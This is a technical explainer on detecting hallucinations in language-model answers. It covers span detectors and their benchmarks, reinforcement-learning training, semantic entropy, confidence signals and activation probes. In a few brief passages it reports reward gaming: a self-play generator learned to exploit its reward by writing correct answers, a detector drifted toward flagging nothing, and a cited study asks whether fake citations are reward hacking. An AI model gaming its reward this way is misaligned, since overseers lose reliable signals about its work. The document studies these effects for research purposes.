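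A span detector receives the source and the answer and returns a list of faulty spans, each with a start and end position. An empty list means the detector found nothing wrong, so every span detector also gives a verdict on the whole answer. Some detectors label each token of the answer. Others write out the faulty phrases, and a program finds them in the answer. Neither kind can mark an omission, because the missing content has no words in the answer.

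### Scoring the overlap

The usual score treats each character position as a separate item. Let $P$ be the set of positions that the detector marks and $G$ the set that the annotators marked:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

Suppose the detector marks "by 28 per cent", which is 14 characters with the spaces. If the annotators marked "28 per cent", the overlap is 11 characters and the F1 is 22/25, or 0.88. If they marked only "28", the overlap is two characters and the F1 is 4/16, or 0.25. The detector found the error in both cases, and a doctor checking it would look up the same figure.

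The score also gives long errors more weight than short ones. In the trial summary, the annotators might mark "28 per cent" (11 characters), "No participant withdrew" (23) and the whole sentence about the prize (42 without its full stop). A detector that missed only the wrong percentage would score 0.92, and one that missed only the prize would score 0.62. For a doctor, missing the percentage is surely worse. RAGTruth's standard score pools the characters of all answers before computing precision and recall, so one invented sentence can outweigh several wrong figures in other answers.

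Some datasets instead use intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of characters marked by both sides divided by the number marked by at least one. The two cases above would score 0.79 and 0.14.

### RAGTruth and its labelling rules

RAGTruth covers three tasks. In question answering, models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. In data-to-text writing, they described a restaurant or bar from a structured listing and up to three customer reviews. In summarisation, they condensed news articles. Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, each responded to 2,965 inputs. The standard split has 15,090 answers for training and 2,700 for testing. Models hallucinated in 69 per cent of data-to-text answers, compared with about 30 per cent in the other two tasks.

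Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it where they differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8 per cent of the time on whole answers and 78.8 per cent on spans. They labelled each span as either "conflict", which the source contradicts, or "baseless information", which can't be verified from the source, and marked it as evident or subtle. The 28 per cent in the trial summary would be an evident conflict, and the prize would be evident baseless information. A remark that patients welcomed the weekly dosing would be subtle baseless information, because it adds a sentiment that the source doesn't contain. Baseless information was much more common than conflict.

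Several labelling rules could reasonably have been different. The annotators marked unsupported statements even if they might be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the article doesn't name. They also marked claims that a restaurant lacked a feature when its listing had left that field blank. Both kinds have their own tags, so users can leave them out. The rules also affect how much text to mark. In one example, a passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks but says the best pictures come between 24 and 30. The annotated span is "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". A detector that marked only "20 and 32" would have an F1 of 0.27 on this example.

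### PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM

RAGTruth covers only English, and human labelling is expensive. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built a larger dataset, PsiloQA, almost entirely by machine. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages, and 24 other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o compared each response with the passage and the reference answer and marked the discrepancies. After filtering, PsiloQA has 63,792 training examples and 2,897 test examples. The labelling cost about $535.

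Three people checked 100 of the English examples. Their combined marks had an IoU of 71.0 with GPT-4o's, while pairs of people averaged 76.8, so GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as closely as they agreed with each other. The collection also differs from RAGTruth in that nearly four in five answers contain a hallucination and most of the marked spans are shorter than five words.

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 research competition, supplies human labels for the same 14 languages. Its test set has 1,902 answers from a pool of 38 models, with about 100 to 150 answers per language. Rykov and colleagues trained a small multilingual model on PsiloQA and found that training on all the languages together usually worked better than training on each alone. On the German part of Mu-SHROOM, joint training raised IoU from 38.4 to 64.1. The English score hardly changed, probably because PsiloQA already had nearly 23,000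 English examples.

### Labelling tokens and hiding them

LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski introduced in 2025, is a token classifier. It builds on ModernBERT, an encoder, meaning a model that reads a text and computes a list of numbers for each token without writing anything. After training on RAGTruth, it reads the source, the question and the answer together and labels each answer token as supported or hallucinated. The larger version has about 0.4 billion parameters and needs only one pass through the text. It doesn't show which part of the source led to the label. (Probes on a language model's internal activations can also score single words.)

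Yamada and Arase use the same encoder to detect hallucinated tokens and find the relevant words in the source. Their detector hides one token of the answer and compares the encoder's representation of the gap with its representation of every source token. The confidence score is the similarity to the closest source token, and the detector marks the hidden token as hallucinated if the score falls below 0.68. The closest source token serves as evidence, which a reader could use as a simple explanation. Training raises the confidence for supported spans and lowers it for hallucinated ones.

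The detector works well on invented material but badly on contradictions. It caught 76 per cent of the characters in evident baseless information but only 16 per cent in evident conflicts. If it hides "28" in the trial summary's "cut relapses by 28 per cent", the gap closely resembles the place in the source where "18" appears, so confidence is high even though the number is wrong. Nothing in the source resembles the sentence about the prize, so confidence there is low. In a real case, an answer stated that a pharmacists' association had "urged" certain laws that it opposed. The detector matched "urged" to the verb in the source and accepted it with a confidence of 0.79.

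On question answering, its recall was 82.7 per cent, compared with 62.1 for LettuceDetect, but its precision was 40.9 per cent, compared with LettuceDetect's 66.9. It also has to process the whole text again for every token in the answer.

### Training a model to reason about spans

A language model can instead write out its reasoning before it lists the unsupported phrases. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, found that reasoning gave Qwen models little or no benefit on a single attempt, but helped a great deal when they kept the best of many attempts. The models could evidently reason well but did so unreliably, a kind of problem that reinforcement learning can address.

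Their method, RL4HS, rewards each attempt with its character-level F1, and gives a reward of 1 if both the detector and the annotators marked nothing. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same answer. An attempt's advantage is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A hypothetical example with four attempts at each of two answers shows what can go wrong.

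| Annotators marked | Detector marks | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "28" | "28" | 1 | +1.68 |
| "28" | "by 28 per cent" | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| "28" | "412 adults" | 0 | −0.76 |
| "28" | Nothing | 0 | −0.76 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 1 | +1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 1 | +1 |
| Nothing | "412 adults" | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | "in Denmark" | 0 | −1 |

Training discourages the attempt that marked "by 28 per cent", even though it found the error. Attempts that mark nothing have an average advantage of +0.41, while those that mark something average −0.25, because an empty list is easier to get exactly right than a span. Su and colleagues observed the same bias in real training, where precision stayed high but recall gradually fell as the model learned to mark less.

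RL4HS halves the advantages for all attempts at error-free answers, a change called Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO). This moves the two averages in the example to +0.08 and −0.05. Halving the reward for a correct empty list would not help, because dividing by the standard deviation would restore the advantage to +1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CAPO raised recall from 47.3 to 51.2 per cent and F1 from 54.2 to 55.9.

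CAPO does not help with attempts that mark a few characters too many. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOPO* that when a span is only a few words long, one misplaced token can cut the reward from 1.0 to 0.2. Hard examples are also a problem, because if every attempt in a group scores zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that answer.

SOPO keeps the overlap reward but adds a teacher during training. When an attempt scores below 0.6, a larger model that has seen the annotators' spans may point out the faulty reasoning step and ask a leading question, but is instructed not to reveal the answer. The detector can then try again, for up to six turns. Its reward is the average over its turns, minus a fifth for each extra turn, so it gains little by waiting for hints. The 0.6 cutoff also keeps training from fitting an annotator's exact span boundaries too closely.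 When Dong and colleagues let the teacher reveal the facts, the final score dropped by 1.7 points.

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removed span overlap from the reward because its training examples come from a second small model, the generator, which can write a hallucinated answer but can't reliably label the faulty words. The detector still lists spans, but its reward is 1 if its verdict on the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The generator's reward rises as the detector catches its hallucination less often, but is zero if the detector never catches it. Without further checks, the generator learned to write correct answers, which the detector didn't flag. The generator therefore gets a reward only if its answer omits the known correct answer or names something absent from both the question and the source.

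The two models take turns training. In a control experiment with a fixed generator, the detector's average on LLM-AggreFact, the claim-checking benchmark, rose from 82.5 to 83.3 after one round and then fell to 73.6. When the generator kept learning, the detector reached 84.4. These scores are for whole answers or claims, so they don't show whether self-play helps the detector mark unsupported spans.

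### Results on RAGTruth

Dong and colleagues compared these approaches on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers.

| Detector | Trained on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| o3 | No | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion parameters | Yes | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | Yes | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
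| LettuceDetect-Large | Yes | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| SOPO-4B | Yes | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

The figures for GPT-5 and o3 come from the 2025 RL4HS study, and the comparison includes no newer proprietary model. Over ten test runs each, SOPO scored 3.6 points higher than a CAPO version of the same model, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 5.8. Each method had only one full training run, so part of the difference could be due to luck in training. CAPO's advantage over plain GRPO shrank to about a quarter of a point.

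SOPO's F1 on whole answers is 84.8, more than 20 points above its span score. It is much easier to tell that an answer contains an error than to mark the same characters an annotator marked. Supervised training alone reached 84.7 on whole answers, so the reinforcement learning helped almost entirely with locating the error.

LettuceDetect-Large scored slightly higher than SOPO on question answering (64.4 against 63.9) but much lower on summaries (44.6 against 55.7). SOPO generates about 750 tokens of reasoning and output per answer. LettuceDetect, a small classifier, generates none, so it remains a sensible choice for a busy question-answering service. Longer reasoning also isn't necessarily sound. Huang, Wen and colleagues found in *RLSeek* that wrong predictions by reasoning detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that didn't refer explicitly to evidence in the source.

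### How much of the lead comes from RAGTruth's conventions

GPT-5 finds more of the annotated text than SOPO but has lower precision. Its precision and recall imply that it marks about 2.3 times as many characters as the annotators did, while SOPO marks about 0.9 times as many. Some of the excess must be false alarms. Some may be extra words around real errors, or inferences that the annotators considered fair, and the scores don't show how much of each there is. A detector trained on 15,000 examples has learned where RAGTruth's annotators usually stop marking, whereas GPT-5 had only a prompt.

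Most of SOPO's improvement over its starting point came from supervised training on the dataset, which raised Qwen3-4B from 43.6 to 58.7. SOPO's further steps added 4.6 points. But supervised training can teach a model both to find errors and to place span boundaries. Whole-answer scores help distinguish the two, since those scores don't depend on boundaries. In the original RAGTruth tests, a fine-tuned Llama 2 led GPT-4-turbo by 24 points on spans and 15 on whole answers. Yang and colleagues later found that a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model led GPT-4o with reasoning by only about 4 points on whole answers.

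Results on other datasets also suggest that the conventions matter. Rykov and colleagues trained the same small encoder on different data and tested it on the English part of Mu-SHROOM. Its IoU was 40.3 after training on RAGTruth's question-answering examples and 58.5 after training on English PsiloQA. Training on both sets together gave 55.9, so PsiloQA's larger size may not fully explain the gap. Adding the RAGTruth examples to PsiloQA lowered the score, as one would expect if the two sets follow different marking conventions, though they also contain different kinds of error because the PsiloQA models answered without a source.

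The same study also compares LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth, with a general model on a different dataset. On English PsiloQA, the smaller LettuceDetect had an IoU of 43.3, and Qwen2.5-32B with three worked examples had 40.0. Qwen scored higher on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks characters from most to least suspect, by 63.2 to 54.2. LettuceDetect therefore had no clear lead, although the worked examples gave Qwen some information about PsiloQA's conventions.

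Other results suggest that some of what the models learn carries over to new tasks and datasets. Su and colleagues trained RL4HS on two of RAGTruth's tasks and tested it on the third, where it still beat the general Qwen reasoning models and GPT-4o-mini. All three tasks share the same labelling rules, though, and GPT-5 and o3 weren't in that test. SOPO, also trained on RAGTruth, had an F1 of 73.9 on English PsiloQA, higher than on RAGTruth itself, but a high F1 is easier to reach on a dataset where most answers contain an error. On PsiloQA, Dong and colleagues compared SOPO only with versions of the same model trained on RAGTruth with CAPO and GRPO.

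The lead over the strongest general models disappears when the task is to judge whole claims. Before self-play, the detector that Yang and colleagues tested on LLM-AggreFact averaged 82.5 across all 11 datasets, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2, though it scored higher on the RAGTruth portion (93.5 against 89.2). Two rounds of self-play on other material raised its average to 84.4 but lowered its RAGTruth score to 88.1.

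The trained detectors therefore probably owe a large part of their lead on spans to familiarity with the labelling conventions, but these studies don't establish how much. A fairer test would give current general models RAGTruth's labelling rules and some worked examples, then compare them with the trained detectors on a dataset that neither was trained on.

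## Detecting errors from repeated answers and stated confidence

Suppose the doctor has no copy of the trial account and asks a chatbot how much weekly dosing cut relapses. The chatbot answers 28 per cent. A program can't check the figure without a source, but it can look for signs that the model is uncertain. It can repeat the question and check whether the answer changes, read the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or prompt the model to state its confidence. All three methods assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong.

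### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of outcomes. Semantic entropy measures the spread over the meanings of answers, so "18 per cent" and "It cut them by 18 per cent" count as one outcome. Entropy over the exact wording would be misleading because it would count them as two.

The program starts by sampling several answers to the same question, often ten. It uses a fairly high temperature, the setting that controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. An entailment classifier or a language model compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and an answer that matches none starts a new group. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

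$$SE = -\sum_c p(c) \ln p(c)$$

Say that six of the chatbot's ten answers are 18 per cent, three are 28 and one is 8. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree give 0, and ten that all differ give 2.30. The program flags the question if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose.

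Counting answers this way gives the discrete version, which works with any chatbot. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, averaging the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens so that long answers don't look uncertain just because they are long.

The score applies to the question, not to a particular answer, so it is 0.90 whether the chatbot told the doctor 18 or 28 per cent. It is more informative to report that the model, asked ten times, gave 18 per cent six times, 28 per cent three times and 8 per cent once. This explanation has high fidelity because the detector bases its score only on these counts. The doctor can't tell from it which answer is right, but can see which statistic to look up.

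### The original tests and later ones

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the best-known version in *Nature* in 2024, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It built on work that Kuhn and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Farquhar's team aimed to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

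Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, questions from Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each set. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wording scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The test counted every wrong answer, including consistent ones that semantic entropy can't catch, but the researchers also withheld the supporting passages to provoke arbitrary errors, which favours a method designed to find them.

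A later comparison in *RePPL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is less favourable to semantic entropy. On four question sets combined, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.739, 0.745 and 0.693 for three newer models, while a simple average of word probabilities, which needs no extra answers, had 0.739, 0.806 and 0.780. Part of the difference may come from the marking, since marking rules can change the ranking of uncertainty methods. *RePPL* counted an answer as a hallucination if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer below 0.9, so a correct answer in unusual words could count as wrong.

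*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy is unreliable on its own because small changes to a model can considerably shift the probabilities of whole answers.

### Longer answers

Ten biographies of the same person will differ even if every statement in them is true, because one may begin with family and another with career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers and the original claim, and averaged the entropy over the claim's questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little written about them online, this method distinguished true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

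*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) samples several more responses to the original prompt and checks each sentence of the first response against them. The less the other responses support a sentence, the higher its score. The review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes three ways of comparing the responses: by the frequency of short word sequences, by the similarity of sentences, and by the answers each response gives to the same questions. Asking a language model to make the comparison worked best in the original study but needed the most computation. On 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people, SelfCheckGPT outperformed several other methods, including some based on word probabilities.

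The method has two weaknesses. It treats a true detail as suspicious if the model happens to mention it in only one version, and it gives a single score to a sentence that mixes true and false claims. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores subject-relation-object triples instead of whole sentences, so a reader could see how many of the other versions support the 412 adults and how many support the 28 per cent.

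### Word probabilities

A program with access to the model's token probabilities can score an answer without generating anything more. The usual score for an answer of $T$ tokens is the average negative log-probability (perplexity is $e$ raised to this number):

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model writes "28 per cent" with probabilities of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.99, the score is 0.54, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.58 per token. The high probabilities of "per" and "cent" hide much of the uncertainty about the number. Using the lowest probability instead identifies "28" as the uncertain token, and a display could highlight it and show that the model gave "18" a probability of 0.7.

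Word probabilities measure confidence in the wording as well as in the fact, so a correct answer can score lower than an invented one if its phrasing is less common. In an extreme case, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models produced invented references with less uncertainty than real ones, because a plausible author and year are easier to write than the details of a real reference are to recall. Uncertainty therefore flagged real citations more than invented ones. Checking whether the cited work exists avoids this problem.

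Small models can also assign a probability near 1 to every token of a wrong answer. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, and its token uncertainty rounded to zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. If "D" had a probability near 1 under the same prompt and temperature, all five samples would almost certainly have been D, so they must have been drawn with different settings. This illustrates Alansari and Luqman's warning that agreement-based methods depend heavily on the prompts and the sampling.

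### RePPL and the words in the question

Highlighting "28" shows where the answer is doubtful, but not which words in the question made it doubtful. RePPL assigns uncertainty to words in both the question and the answer. It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from earlier tokens as it writes. The attention weights give a rough measure of how much each word of the question influenced each word of the answer.

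RePPL samples ten answers and, for each one, computes the average weight of every question token. For each token $i$, it then divides the standard deviation of the ten averages by their mean to get the relative variation, $r_i$. With the recommended settings, the token's uncertainty is $\ln(1 + r_i)$. A token whose average weight is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05 scores 0.41, while one with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.10. A question word therefore scores highly if the model relied on it a lot in some answers and little in others.

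Each word of the answer is scored by its negative log-probability, as before. To score the whole answer, the method adds a small constant to the average uncertainty of the question tokens, then multiplies the sum by a similar average for the answer. This second average divides by the typical length of the sampled answers instead of the answer's own length, because Huang and colleagues noticed that a model's single most likely answer tends to be shorter than its samples when the model is certain.

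On the combined question sets, RePPL had an average AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.808 for the next best method that needed no training. The evidence for its explanations is much weaker. Huang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring question words from the calculation to test whether the rest were enough to detect hallucinations. With three-quarters of the words removed, the AUROC on trivia questions fell only from 0.797 to 0.786. But the AUROC of a cruder score based on the maximum attention weight also hardly changed, from 0.626 to 0.624, so the test doesn't establish that the highlighted words triggered the error. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights don't fully match what a person would expect.

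### Confidence in words

The doctor could ask the chatbot how sure it is, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "fairly confident". The stated confidence is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) cites earlier research showing that self-reported certainty is often unreliable, and some training methods aim to make it more reliable.

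A related method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that it seemed to work better in larger models.

Asking a model about a claim separately from its original answer may help detect errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 per cent. These figures measure only recall, not how often the models would also reject their own correct claims.

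The closest evidence on current models comes from their confidence when judging text for hallucinations, which may differ from their confidence in their own answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that wrong verdicts by OpenAI's gpt-6-sol were most common in its highest confidence band, which also contained most of its correct verdicts. Another judge, clef, made only 10 per cent of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above. High confidence therefore means different things in different models, so a user needs to know a model's record before relying on its confidence.

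Stated confidence also gives the reader little to check. A model that says it is 90 per cent confident can give a reason, but that reason is itself generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the figure.

### Errors that repeat

If the chatbot wrongly answers 28 per cent all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. This can happen, for instance, when a model has learned a common misconception in training.

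In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples, using four models and two sets of questions. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if it was the model's most likely answer and 15 samples all meant the same thing as it. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
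|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy could not catch the repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors on which the model's answers agreed. It can even do worse than chance, since some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors. The drop in the other two signals, word probability and P(True), is more informative. Repeated errors also tend to have high word probabilities, and a model asked to judge its own answer, as in P(True), often approves them, although P(True) held up best.

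Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up more of the total, and sampling will catch a smaller share of errors. The study covers only short factual questions and no model released after 2024, so it is uncertain whether the trend holds for other tasks or newer models.

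Two other studies give rates, though each counts something different. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model could answer correctly when asked directly, then varied the surrounding prompt until the model gave a wrong answer. Between 9 and 43 per cent of these wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty (word probability or semantic entropy). They set the threshold for "high" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, so raising it would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

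Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, started from wrong answers by two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question about ten times and also varied the instructions and sampling settings. For 62 per cent of the wrong answers, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36 per cent, every variation produced a wrong one, though not necessarily the same one, so this isn't a rate of self-consistent errors. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.)

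These results suggest that rewording a question can expose a repeated error, since a model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to one wording may answer another correctly. They also suggest allowing the model to say that it doesn't know. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to do so, persistent confident errors fell from 36 to 4 per cent of the total. These figures overstate the improvement, because a question no longer counted as a persistent confident error if the model expressed uncertainty under even one variation. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

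Comparing a model's answers with those of a different model can also help detect errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6 per cent of cases. *SAC3* (2023) is an early method that compares answers from two models. If the other model answers 18 per cent every time, the disagreement gives the doctor good reason to look the figure up, even though each model's own answers are consistent.

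### Questions with several good answers

A chatbot asked ten times to name a Danish city might answer Copenhagen six times, Aarhus three times and Odense once. The semantic entropy is again 0.90 nats, but every answer is correct. Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish between uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty inherent in the question, and the formula can't separate the two.

The same thing can happen when a question has one answer but leaves the level of detail open. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in two others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Merging answers whenever one entails the other would fix this example, but a vague answer such as "in the 1990s" would match any year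 in that decade.

It might be better to count answers as disagreeing only when they can't both be right. Two different launch years would count, but two cities given in reply to a request for a Danish city would not. Showing the different answers also limits the harm from a false warning, because a reader who sees three Danish cities will ignore it. This helps less with technical questions, where the reader may not know whether two answers are compatible.

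Sampling can flag a correct answer as an error even when a question has only one correct answer. *SAC3* gives an example in which ChatGPT's answer at zero temperature was correct but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong. A program that withholds answers when the samples disagree would withhold this correct one.

### The cost of asking again

The methods differ greatly in how much they add to the cost of one short answer.

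| Method | Extra text to generate | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | None | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | One short reply | Text only |
| Discrete semantic entropy | About ten answers | Text only |
| RePPL | Ten answers | Token probabilities and attention weights |
| Sampling a second model as well | 10 to 20 answers | Text only |

Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers. Ten answers that agree need nine comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45, with each comparison made in both directions. For a long text, such as a biography with 35 claims, asking two questions per claim and sampling three answers per question would require 210 short answers, in addition to splitting the text into claims and comparing the answers.

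Several newer methods try to reduce this. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy from fewer samples, using Bayesian statistics to track how uncertain the estimate still is. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. This replaces the pairwise entailment tests, but it could put "18 per cent" and "28 per cent" in the same group because the sentences are so alike. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the sampling by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations.

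Sampling a small model to decide when to use a larger one can save little computation. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so in the multiple-choice example, five samples from the half-billion-parameter model take nearly as much computation as one equally long answer from the 3-billion-parameter model. For that pair of models, it would be simpler to use the larger one for every question.

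## Detecting errors from a model's internal activations

If a chatbot gives a doctor the same wrong figure ten times in a row, repeating the question does not expose the error. But the model's internal activations may differ from those behind its correct answers, and a small classifier called a probe can learn the difference. Researchers also change the activations and record how the answers change, which gives evidence about why a model makes an error.

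### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher has the model answer many questions with known answers and labels each reply right or wrong. The researcher then runs each question and reply through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token. This record, called a hidden state, is usually a list of thousands of numbers. The researcher trains a classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states, then uses replies held back from training to choose a threshold for flagging an answer.

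The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$, it computes the probability of an error as

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where training sets a weight in $w$ for each number in $h$, as well as the constant $b$. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with weights 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1. If the model's state at "28" is (2, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73. If its state at "18" is (0.5, 1), the sum is −1.25 and the probability is 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the 28.

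A probe can read a model's state before or after the model answers, and *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats these as separate tasks. A probe that reads only the question can predict that the model will probably get it wrong, but its score is the same whatever the model then answers, for example 18 or 28.

Running a probe takes very little time. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds for several probes, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer. Most of the work in building a probe is labelling the training data.

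### Where the signal is strongest

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested which tokens are most useful for detecting errors. Four models, all versions of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, answered questions from ten datasets in free text, and the researchers trained probes on different layers and tokens. Earlier studies had often used the last token of the reply, but the probes did best on the part that makes the answer right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The signal was already strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. Middle and later layers usually worked best.

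The table shows AUROCs for two of the models on trivia and mathematics.

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

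The method in the first row needs no probe. It uses the raw scores from which the model computes its word probabilities, and on Llama 3 it beats a probe that reads only the question. This may help explain a less favourable result for probes in *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), which compared them with output confidence on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. Confidence was the better detector for every model above 410 million parameters, by up to 0.157. Roy and colleagues conclude that probes are best suited to flagging questions before the model answers, when there is no output to measure.

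None of their models had more than 7 billion parameters, and size seems to matter. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested the newer Qwen3.5 models on multiple-choice questions. The best of four layers gave an AUROC of 0.70 for the 0.8-billion-parameter chat model and 0.87 for the 9-billion one.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. In some cases where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right, choosing the answer the probe rated most likely to be correct raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The activations therefore contain information about correctness that the model's usual choice of answer does not reflect. This method can't help when none of the sampled answers is correct.

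### Transfer to other questions

A probe trained on trivia may have learned something specific to trivia. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most scores were above chance, but the measure also gave credit to probes that consistently ranked answers backwards. Setting those probes aside, most scores were no better than those of the lowest-token-score method in the table, which needs no training. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two of common-sense reasoning.

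Newer studies report the same weakness. In *DECK* (2026), probes trained on Llama 3 8B's trivia answers at four different layers had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.74 on other trivia questions. On SelfAware, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions, the probes at two of those layers failed and those at the other two were only slightly better than chance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested a general truthfulness probe on model-written references and found an AUROC of 0.434, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on references had an AUROC of about 0.89 on references from new questions.

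Models make more errors on hard questions, so even that higher score may reflect the probe recognising hard questions rather than detecting anything about the answer. The citation study's registered plan therefore allowed the researchers to call the signal evidence of fabrication only if their probe outperformed one trained on a measure of question difficulty.

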